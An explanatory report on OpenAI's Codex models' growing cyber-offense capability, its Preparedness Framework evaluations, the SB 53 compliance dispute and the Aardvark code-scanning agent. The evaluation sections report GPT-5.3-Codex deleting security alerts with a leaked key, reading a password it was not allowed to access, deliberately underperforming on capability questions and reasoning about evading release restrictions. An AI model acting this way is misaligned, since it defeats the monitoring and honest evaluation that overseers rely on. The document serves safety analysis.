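# OpenAI's cyber-defense commitments and the rising cyber capability of its Codex models

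## The Codex models, the Preparedness Framework and the defensive programs

OpenAI sells Codex, an AI agent that writes and repairs software. From the second half of 2025, the models that run Codex became much better at finding and attacking weaknesses in software, according to the safety documents OpenAI publishes with its models. Over the same months, OpenAI announced several programs for defenders, the people who keep computer systems secure. It built an agent that looks for flaws in source code, offered security teams free use of its models, and began to give verified users capabilities that it restricts for everyone else. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, which, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), was its first model at "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety policy.

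### Why coding skill becomes hacking skill

A coding agent runs a language model in a loop with tools. The model reads a project's files, makes a change, runs a command or a test, and uses the output to choose its next step. Codex does this on a programmer's own machine or on an isolated virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, by default without network access. OpenAI has tuned a line of models for this work. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), it trained one of them, GPT-5-Codex, with reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for good results) on real coding tasks, so that the model would keep running tests until they passed.

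Long tasks were the harder problem. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and an hour of commands and error messages can fill it. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, was the first OpenAI model trained to work across several windows by compaction: it shortens its own working history and carries on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) puts the reach of a single task at millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. (A system card is the document in which OpenAI reports a model's safety tests, capability findings and safeguards.)

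An attacker breaking into a system works much like someone debugging unfamiliar code, guessing where it might fail, trying an input, reading a long log and usually having to guess again. OpenAI says that most cyber challenges are limited by this need to explore many paths, because the commands produce verbose logs that fill the context window. Compaction relieves that limit and lets the model search in what the company calls an "almost brute-force" way. This is OpenAI's own explanation, but it fits the scores. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the success rate on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver must break a program to recover a hidden string, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. If the explanation is right, training a model for long software tasks also gives it some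 offensive skill, whether or not the company intends it.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone make the software do things its owner did not intend. An exploit is code or a series of steps that takes advantage of the flaw. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw.

In 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model specialized for security work, to study V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that V8's compiler skipped a safety check when it converted values to integers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, the compiler might wrongly assume that the position was inside the list and omit the check that would have caught the error. An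 attacker could then read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. The attacker would generally need another vulnerability to escape V8's sandbox, an isolated area that limits damage, and the model found one. Security researchers call such a combination an exploit chain.

Both V8 flaws were zero-days, vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker, when the model found them. OpenAI's researchers checked the findings and reported them to Google through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and withholds the details while the maker prepares a patch. Google then issued a fix. The compiler flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-15903 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalog of known flaws. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the catalog grew by more than 40,000 entries in 2024.

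The researchers' work on V8 looked much like an attacker's until disclosure. Security people call such knowledge and tools dual use. A defender often has to build a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real and worth fixing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come before a repair or a break-in. A model that refuses everything that looks offensive will therefore turn away many defenders.

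### How the Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company judges the danger of a model's capabilities and what it must do in response. OpenAI first published the policy in December 2023 and used version 2, dated 15 April 2025, to assess the Codex models. The framework covers only "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, far more than most cybercrime causes.

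The company has three "tracked categories" of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not possible with the tools of about 2021) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Each category has two thresholds. OpenAI's shorter account, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and that Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. Version 2 dropped the "low" and "medium" levels because they had played no part in practice. A model can therefore improve a great deal below the High threshold without any change in its formal status.

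Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, and for each one it decides in advance what score would indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. The testers are supposed to imitate a capable adversary, so they use the best tools available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what people might later get the model to do.

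The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as attack exercises by human experts or an outside evaluation. Scores are only part of the decision, since the framework calls for a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. For a model that has crossed a threshold, there is also a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur and how well the protections work against each. The group then advises whether those protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the process. Outsiders test a model when OpenAI thinks this is warranted and feasible, so OpenAI itself decides both whether the model has crossed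 a threshold and whether the protections are sufficient.

A "High" designation also does not necessarily mean that a model has demonstrated that level of capability. OpenAI states in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

### High and Critical in cybersecurity

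OpenAI defines a model as High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating operations from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The terms "reasonably" and "operationally relevant" leave the Safety Advisory Group a lot of discretion. OpenAI's main concern is that a large increase in familiar attacks could upset the present balance between attackers and defenders. It also worries that a model able to act alone for long periods might get past the company's own sandboxes and monitoring, which would undermine its ability to track every other risk.

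A model equipped with tools reaches the higher Critical level if it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets, given only "a high level desired goal".

For a High model, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and tampering, and it needs strong safeguards against misuse before releasing the model to outsiders. Large-scale use inside the company requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning harm the model does without being directed to. For a Critical model, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It must halt further development until it has specified adequate standards for those safeguards.

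The guidelines OpenAI set itself for a High cyber model include contributing to better policies and tools for cyberdefense, but they specify no amount, deadline or test of success. To show that its safeguards against malicious users suffice, OpenAI can point to refusals, monitoring and "trust-based access", which means that the people who get the model are not going to use it for severe harm. A program that verifies defenders and gives them stronger tools can therefore both help defenders and serve as a safeguard.

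The Preparedness Framework's definition of High governs, but OpenAI has also described the level in other words. In December 2025 it said that a High model could either use zero-days to build attacks that work remotely on well-defended systems, or give people meaningful help with complicated, hard-to-detect break-ins at companies or industrial plants. The first criterion sounds closer to the framework's Critical level, without the requirement that the model work unaided and across many systems. The second looks easier to meet than the framework's High, because a model can assist an operation without being able to automate it.

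That wording remained in place for most of 2026, though OpenAI added to it and then promised to revise it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its middle and upper tiers for cyber offense largely repeat the High and Critical definitions, but it sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

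Pressure for a new version of the framework came in August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still unreleased. On 18 August, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. The 2025 text had anticipated an update before any model reached Critical, but OpenAI still applied that text's two conditions when it concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that at the end of September the company was still working on a framework for the safety documents it wanted before large training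 runs.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI replied that the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

### Findings and programs by date

Some terms in the table need explaining. Aardvark, which OpenAI renamed Codex Security in March 2026, is an agent that looks for vulnerabilities in source code, tries to confirm them and proposes patches. API credits are prepaid use of OpenAI's models, not cash. Trusted Access for Cyber is the program for verified users. Daybreak is the name under which OpenAI later grouped its cyber-defense work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) dates it to May 2026.

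| Date | Capability finding | Defensive announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | | Aardvark, in private beta |
| 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: below High | |
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI plans as though each new model could reach High | Plans for a trusted access program, an advisory Frontier Risk Council and free Aardvark scans for some open-source projects |
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex: below High | Invite-only trusted access pilot for vetted security professionals |
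| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex: first model treated as High | Trusted Access for Cyber; $10 million in API credits |
| 6 March 2026 | | Aardvark becomes Codex Security, in research preview |
| April 2026 | | GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work |
| May 2026 | | Daybreak |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra: Critical not ruled out | |
| 10 August 2026 | GPT-5.6-Cyber: High, below Critical | Daybreak expands with two access tiers, Blue and Red; GPT-5.6-Cyber available through Red |
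| 1 September 2026 | Astra: meets Critical | Advanced cyber use of Astra planned for a small group of testers, then through Daybreak Blue |

It is unclear from the dates whether OpenAI presented the programs alongside the findings as part of its case for releasing a stronger model, or as good works that happened to arrive at the same time. The dates also don't show whether anyone quantified how much better defenders did with these tools than they would have done without them.

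## How OpenAI tested its Codex models against the High threshold

Between November 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI ran three successive Codex models through the same three kinds of cyber test. It judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

### Three skills and three tests

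To decide what to measure, OpenAI reviewed past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and concluded that the attackers had needed the same three skills each time. They had to discover advanced exploits that mattered in practice, carry a whole attack through to a goal, and work consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. OpenAI tests exploit discovery with professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, whole attacks with a simulated network called the Cyber Range, and consistency with a benchmark called CVE-Bench.

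The capture-the-flag challenges are public puzzles that an in-house expert has sorted by difficulty. They involve attacking a website or network service, working out how a program functions without seeing its source code, or breaking weak encryption. Each takes at least two linked steps, and copying a textbook example won't solve it. The model gets a Linux computer with common security tools and makes 16 attempts at each challenge. OpenAI reports "pass@12", which normally means the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, so the score reflects the model's best work rather than its typical work. OpenAI warns that these puzzles follow scripted paths and test skills in isolation. They don't show whether a model could run a campaign that requires deceiving people, coordinating many steps and adapting to an opponent.

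CVE-Bench consists of real vulnerabilities in free and open-source web applications. OpenAI had trouble adapting it to its own systems and ran 34 of the 40 challenges. The model receives a general goal but no description of the flaw and no source code, so it has to probe the application from outside. The score is pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. OpenAI's security staff consider these vulnerabilities relatively straightforward, so the test mostly measures how consistently the model succeeds. Its stated limitation is that it covers only web applications, while flaws in operating systems have broader operational relevance.

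OpenAI built the Cyber Range itself. The model gets an abstract objective inside an imitation company network and has to make a plan, find weaknesses and combine them. It passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. This is the most realistic of the tests, but OpenAI says the scenarios don't yet represent a hardened target, where defenders might notice the intrusion and interrupt it. The networks are also tidier than real ones, which over years of use fill with irrelevant files and machines that make the best route harder to spot.

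### What a pass means

The scoring rules strongly affect what the results mean. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of independent trials, its chance of at least one success in n trials is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds in 5% of trials would therefore have about a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of passing a Cyber Range scenario, about a 46% chance of passing a capture-the-flag challenge under pass@12, and a 5% chance under the pass@1 rule used for CVE-Bench. With a 20% success rate, its chance of passing the Cyber Range scenario would be 97%.

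The generous rule suits attackers who can retry freely, because they need only one success. But on a defended network, each failed attempt may set off an alarm, and an attack with many steps gives the model many chances to fail. If an attack took ten steps and any failure ended it, a model that got each step right 90% of the time would finish about 35% of its attacks, while one that got each step right 87% of the time would finish about 25%. This is presumably why OpenAI wanted a separate measure of consistency.

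The rule also makes individual Cyber Range results noisy. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt fails the scenario 44% of the time, so two such models would get different results about half the time. A difference of one or two scenarios between models is weak evidence that one is better.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the rise from 27% to 76%

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, did much better than earlier OpenAI models. On the Cyber Range, it passed six of the eight scenarios for which OpenAI reported results, partly completed another and failed the hardest, which required keeping control of a machine over an unstable connection. OpenAI had reported results for GPT-5 on four scenarios, and it failed all of them. OpenAI still found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored below the thresholds it associates with possible High capability on both capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench. It attributed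 the CVE-Bench result to inconsistency, writing that "a consistent pattern of mistakes, even occasional ones" was incompatible with attacks at scale.

In December, OpenAI publicized a jump from 27% to 76% on capture-the-flag challenges. Some of that jump came from compaction, which let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max work across as many as ten context windows.

Irregular, a company that tests the cyber abilities of AI models, got a very different result. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 41 challenges of its own and found the model similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 26 challenges but none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 29, including one hard one. Irregular thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Its results did not suggest that the model had reached High by either of the Preparedness Framework's two routes, automated operations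 or automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities.

But Irregular had not made full use of compaction. It had the necessary software but too little time to experiment with it, and OpenAI said that fuller use could have produced higher scores. The most likely explanation for the gap is that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was much more persistent than GPT-5 without knowing much more about security, but this isn't certain because the two sets of challenges differed. Two other outside testers tried compaction on tasks that were not about hacking. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete alone, saw no significant improvement in the time it had. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, saw a slight and uneven improvement. Running the same cyber challenges with and without compaction would show how much of the rise it accounts for.

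The increase is real for anyone who uses the model in Codex, where compaction is part of the product. A successful attack is just as useful to an attacker whether the model got there through insight or by working for longer. But the increase is less useful as a measure of how much the underlying model had learned about security in three months.

The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not meet the criteria for High. It also recommended harder cyber tests, faster investment in safeguards and more care to ensure that outside testers could draw out a model's full ability. It asked OpenAI to consider evaluating cyber harm by avenues other than the two in the framework.

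### GPT-5.2-Codex falls short on consistency

On 10 December, OpenAI warned that its upcoming models were likely to pose a High cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Eight days later, it released GPT-5.2-Codex and again reported that its model was below the High threshold.

*Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2-Codex as OpenAI's most cyber-capable model so far. It had the best capture-the-flag score of any OpenAI model and improved slightly on CVE-Bench, though not enough to meet the threshold. On the Cyber Range, which OpenAI had expanded to 11 scenarios, GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight and its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, passed nine. The newer model failed two scenarios that the older one had solved, and it solved one that the older one had failed, by a route the designers had not intended.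 The one-in-16 rule is noisy, so these results don't establish that the newer model is worse at whole operations, but they don't support a claim of progress either.

This time Irregular ran its tests with compaction switched on, using only medium and hard challenges. The model succeeded in 79% of runs on simulated network attacks, 80% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 49% on evading detection. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 37%, 41% and 43% on a set that included easy challenges. Irregular also calculated the cost of each success, including failed runs, as $5.90 for a vulnerability challenge, $17.90 for an evasion challenge and $32.80 for a network attack. At those prices an attacker could afford many failures, so the model's inconsistency would matter mainly where failing meant getting caught.

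OpenAI's leadership and the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and decided that the model lacked the consistency required for High.

### GPT-5.3-Codex passes all three

Seven weeks later, on 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model to reach the threshold on all three tests.

GPT-5.3-Codex improved unevenly on GPT-5.2-Codex. It matched the older model on capture-the-flag and scored 90% against 87% on CVE-Bench. OpenAI had added four scenarios to the Cyber Range, for a total of 15. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of them, GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 9. The table splits the Cyber Range results into the 11 scenarios from December and the four new ones.

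| Test | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | 76%, below threshold | Higher | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench | Below threshold | 87%, below threshold | 90%, meets threshold |
| Cyber Range, 11 older scenarios | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Cyber Range, 4 new scenarios | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenAI's decision | Below High | Below High | Treated as High |

OpenAI had cited GPT-5.2-Codex's 87% score on CVE-Bench as a reason for keeping it below High. The newer model scored 90%, so if OpenAI left the threshold where it was, the threshold must lie above 87% and no higher than 90%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, for a total of 102 runs, which means the scores correspond to about 89 and 92 successes. A gap of three runs could easily be luck, and is too small for this test to show that one model was consistent enough for High and the other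 was not. OpenAI itself called the two models' performance comparable and described the newer one as only slightly less prone to errors.

The Cyber Range results are better evidence of a change, though weaker than the headline figures of 80% and 53% suggest. GPT-5.3-Codex passed only one more of the 11 older scenarios than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The rest of its lead came from the new scenarios, where it passed two and the earlier models passed none.

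How GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded may be more informative than the count. In one new scenario, it had to notice that a server was running an altered program, find a copy of the program and work out how to attack it. It did this without the key technical details that earlier models had needed from OpenAI in advance. In another, OpenAI's designers had expected the model to look up a vulnerability published in 2025, but it had no web access and found the flaw by experimenting with the service. It was also the first model that OpenAI saw reliably keep control of a machine over the unstable connection on which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed.

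GPT-5.3-Codex also exploited mistakes in the test. In a scenario about avoiding detection, it set off so many alerts that the system blocked it from finishing. It then found a key that the test's builders had accidentally left exposed, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the task. After OpenAI closed the gap, the model kept trying similar things without success, and OpenAI recorded a failure. In a different scenario, it took a password from a logging service it should not have been able to read. After OpenAI fixed that, the model found the intended solution. An intruder in a real network would look for this kind of oversight, so both incidents are evidence of skill.

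The model failed three scenarios in all. Two were new and tested evasion of defenses and attacks on network infrastructure. The other was Leaked Token, the scenario that GPT-5.2-Codex had solved by an unintended route and that OpenAI had since repaired. (OpenAI's commentary credits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with having solved it. Its table of results credits GPT-5.2-Codex, which agrees with the December document and is probably right.)

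### Outside results on GPT-5.3-Codex

Irregular's shorter challenges did not show the same improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of runs on network attacks, 72% on vulnerability research and 53% on evasion. GPT-5.2-Codex, which Irregular ran again for comparison, scored 68%, 75% and 52%. GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not treated as High, equaled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex in every category, with 100%, 80% and 53%.

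The comparison is imperfect because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's Codex software and the GPT-5.2 models in its own software. Irregular's network-attack score for GPT-5.2-Codex also fell from 79% in December to 68% in the new runs, which gives some idea of how much the setup and chance can change a score. Still, these results give little reason to put the High threshold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

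Irregular's longer test, CyScenarioBench, produced the clearest evidence against a High finding. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of its challenges, and neither had GPT-5.2-Codex. *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular's working draft on the method, describes how the company extracts the decisions attackers faced in real incidents, turns them into attack trees (diagrams of the possible routes to a goal and the conditions for each step), and builds new networks on which to test them. Monitoring tools on the network respond to what the model does, and simulated employees differ in how easily they are deceived. Irregular keeps the scenarios private, so a model can't have memorized the answers.

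The benchmark covers much of what OpenAI says its own tests lack. Irregular argues that a model can do well at separate tasks and still fail when it has to order them, choose between routes and recover from its own errors. GPT-5.3-Codex fits that description, since it scored high on short challenges and zero on long ones. Irregular concedes that a simulation can't fully reproduce a working company and that its tools for tracking how errors accumulate are still coarse. The model was also limited to 1,000 turns per challenge in this evaluation. When it gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, Irregular told it to continue.

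Government testers tried GPT-5.3-Codex on real software. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had early access to the model, and its security experts used it to find previously unknown bugs in open-source and proprietary software. The model was still producing new results after more than 50 million tokens and tens of hours of analysis. These findings are relevant to the framework's second route to High, but OpenAI doesn't report how serious the bugs were, whether the model could exploit them or how much the experts contributed. Helping specialists find bugs also falls short of automating the work.

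### Why "cannot rule out" meant High

OpenAI calls strong results on its three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability. If that is right, a model that fails any of them is not High, but a model that passes all three might only be good at scripted puzzles, simple web flaws and undefended networks. The thresholds serve as a warning, and OpenAI calls them "canary thresholds". Until February 2026, each model had missed at least one. When GPT-5.3-Codex reached all of them, OpenAI no longer had grounds for saying that the model was not High, though it also had no test that could prove it was.

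OpenAI resolved the doubt by treating the model as High. Wrongly treating a model as High means spending money on unneeded safeguards and inconveniencing some legitimate users, but wrongly treating it as below High could let people use it for large-scale attacks before the safeguards exist. OpenAI therefore applied its protections against cyber misuse, including Trusted Access for Cyber. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expressed less doubt than the system card did, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

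The reasoning also has a weak point in the models that OpenAI cleared. A failed test rules out High capability only if the testers drew out the model's full ability and the failure wasn't due to chance. Irregular's trouble with compaction shows how easily testers can underestimate a model, and OpenAI regards every such measurement as a lower bound. GPT-5.2-Codex scored close to GPT-5.3-Codex on two of the three tests, and the gap between them on CVE-Bench may be due to chance, so a strict "cannot rule out" standard might have led OpenAI to treat the earlier model as High too.

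Which definition of High OpenAI had in mind also matters. The GPT-5.3-Codex card uses the Preparedness Framework's wording, which is about automation, while the December post's is about exploits against well-defended systems and assistance with complex intrusions. OpenAI's three tests fit the December criteria poorly. None involves a well-defended system, and the model works alone in all three, so they can't measure how much it helps a person. Irregular's judgment that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker is closer to the December wording than anything OpenAI measured. A model that fails to automate an attack could still be of real use to an experienced intruder, which would make it High by the December wording but possibly not by the framework's.

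Once a model had passed all three tests, the tests could no longer distinguish between later models. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) used the same argument, in nearly the same words, to treat GPT-5.4 Thinking as High, though that model scored lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench. Harder benchmarks later showed a difference. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 CyScenarioBench scenarios and could find and exploit serious zero-day vulnerabilities in several real systems. OpenAI still assessed it as High, the same level as a model that had solved none of Irregular's long scenarios.

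### The dispute over California's SB 53

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Nolan (2026) reported on 10 February, in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, that a watchdog group called the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking this law with GPT-5.3-Codex, released days earlier, by departing from its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance".

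The allegation concerned safeguards against misalignment, such as a model sabotaging its developers' research or escaping their control, not safeguards against misuse by hackers. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework requires misalignment safeguards for a High cyber model and that OpenAI lacked them. OpenAI answered that they are necessary only if the model also has long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown any. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

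Both readings have some basis in the framework. Its list of safeguards for High cyber capability includes protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy. OpenAI relies on the words "in conjunction with" from the neighboring description of the risk, which ties the danger of a model evading OpenAI's controls to long-range autonomy. Under a separate table, OpenAI should also prepare a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with long-range autonomy is High in any category.

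The Midas Project's reading follows the text more closely. The requirement is unconditional where it appears, and if autonomy alone were the trigger, the separate table would already cover it. OpenAI's reading fits the requirement's purpose, because a model that can't act alone for long is unlikely to escape or carry out sabotage. Long before the dispute, an outside commentary from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, gave an interpretation similar to the Midas Project's. It listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but qualified this with "probably".

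OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous. It explained its intended meaning in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card and promised to clarify the wording in future versions of the framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules had been unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model.

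On OpenAI's reading, the deciding question was whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it lacked robust tests and thresholds for this ability and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line work. It told Nolan that the results, along with the judgment of internal experts including the Safety Advisory Group, had not shown long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this ability, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks of autonomous work.

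OpenAI thus handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate whole cyber operations because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. These positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a model could be High by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities without being able to run an attack alone. But OpenAI had said that it could not rule out either route to High, and automating an attack from start to finish is close to its own example of long-range autonomy. It had also written that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about hacking, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards under its own reading of the framework.

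Some evidence from outside testers favored OpenAI. In November, METR had estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 42 minutes. It judged that, unless the trend broke sharply, development over the next six months was unlikely to produce a model that could acquire resources and evade shutdown by itself. GPT-5.3-Codex came out within that period and failed every CyScenarioBench challenge, which also suggests limited autonomy.

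When Apollo Research explicitly instructed GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage another model's training in a sandbox, the model averaged 0.88 out of 1 on a best-of-ten score, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It rarely acted deceptively without being told to, but it sometimes gave deliberately poor answers to questions about its biological or chemical knowledge. In some cases it reasoned openly about avoiding restrictions on its release. Apollo said the improvement at sabotage might weaken safety arguments that depend on a model being incapable of it. The tasks were short, though, and did not test whether the model could hide its actions from people watching for them.

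OpenAI had been monitoring its employees' use of Codex for five months, and it took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. But it reviewed activity only after the fact, and it acknowledged that the monitoring could not prevent harm in the way an adequate report on internal safeguards would require. If the Midas Project's reading of the framework is right, OpenAI did not meet its own requirements when it released the model.

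A violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company write its own safety plan and change it as needed, so long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the company called on California in August 2026 to make the law stricter, and that one expert suggested this might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

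## Aardvark and Codex Security: how the agent works and what OpenAI reported about it

Before OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, it had built Aardvark, an agent that helps defenders find flaws in code. OpenAI announced Aardvark on 30 October 2025. The agent ran on GPT-5 and had by then spent several months checking code from OpenAI and a few outside partners.

At first, only a small group of organizations could join. According to OpenAI's *Aardvark Private Beta Interest Form*, they had to keep their code on GitHub's cloud service and give feedback. OpenAI promised not to train its models on their code.

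### From threat model to patch

A software project's code is usually kept in a repository, which also records every change. Each recorded change is called a commit. Aardvark begins by reading the whole repository and writing a threat model, which describes what needs protecting, where an attacker could get in and which parts of the program trust each other. The agent needs the threat model to judge whether something odd in the code is a security risk. For example, a function that deletes files may be fine if only administrators can reach it, but dangerous if any visitor can.

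The code doesn't always show whether a visitor can reach the function, because that may depend on how the company has set up its servers. A wrong guess at this stage affects every later judgment, so users can read and edit the threat model. OpenAI's *Codex Security setup* tells them to correct it after the first findings appear. Correcting it also changes how the agent ranks problems.

Next the agent checks each new commit against the threat model and the rest of the code. When a user first connects a repository, the agent also searches the project's history, working back from the newest commit as far as the user has chosen. This can take several hours. The agent may miss flaws that are older than the chosen window or that arise from several changes that each look harmless.

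If the agent suspects a flaw, it tries to trigger the flaw in a sandbox. Making the program crash or leak data it should protect is much better evidence than an argument from reading the code. But the agent can't always do this, and OpenAI's developer post *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* says that validation happens "where practical". A project may need a database, special hardware or a long build that the sandbox can't provide. The agent then has to either report a flaw it hasn't confirmed or omit one that may be real.

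Even a completed attempt can give a misleading result, because a flaw that depends on exact timing may not appear in a few tries, and an outsider may not be able to cause the same crash on the real system that the agent caused in the sandbox. In its guidance on reading a scan, OpenAI tells users to look at the remaining uncertainty, whether an attacker could realistically reach the flaw, and any areas the agent put off.

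Finally, Codex writes a patch, Aardvark scans it, and a person decides whether to use it. A model that has misunderstood a flaw may also approve a patch that doesn't fix it. When it can do so safely, the later version of the product adds a test that fails before the patch and passes afterward; otherwise, it records what it couldn't prove. A patch can also break something else, so OpenAI's help page *Codex Security* recommends a normal human review and a separate Codex review of each patch. The agent never changes the code by itself, so the flaw remains until someone has time to read the patch and merge it.

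### How this differs from older tools

OpenAI stressed at launch that Aardvark does not rely on fuzzing or software composition analysis. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. It requires little understanding of the code, but an ordinary fuzzer misses flaws that don't cause a crash, such as one that shows a customer another customer's files. Software composition analysis lists the outside components in a project and compares their versions with catalogs of known flaws. It can spot an outdated library but can't find a new flaw in the project's own code.

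Static analysis is closer to what Aardvark does. A static analyzer examines code without running it, typically by tracing untrusted input through the program and reporting any that reaches a risky operation unchecked. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) describes a case where this falls short (SAST stands for static application security testing). A web application receives the address of a page to send the user to. It checks the address against a list of permitted ones, decodes the special characters in it, and then redirects the user. An analyzer can detect the check, but because decoding comes afterward, an address that passed may turn into one that should have been rejected. Express, a widely used web framework, had a flaw of this general kind in 2024.

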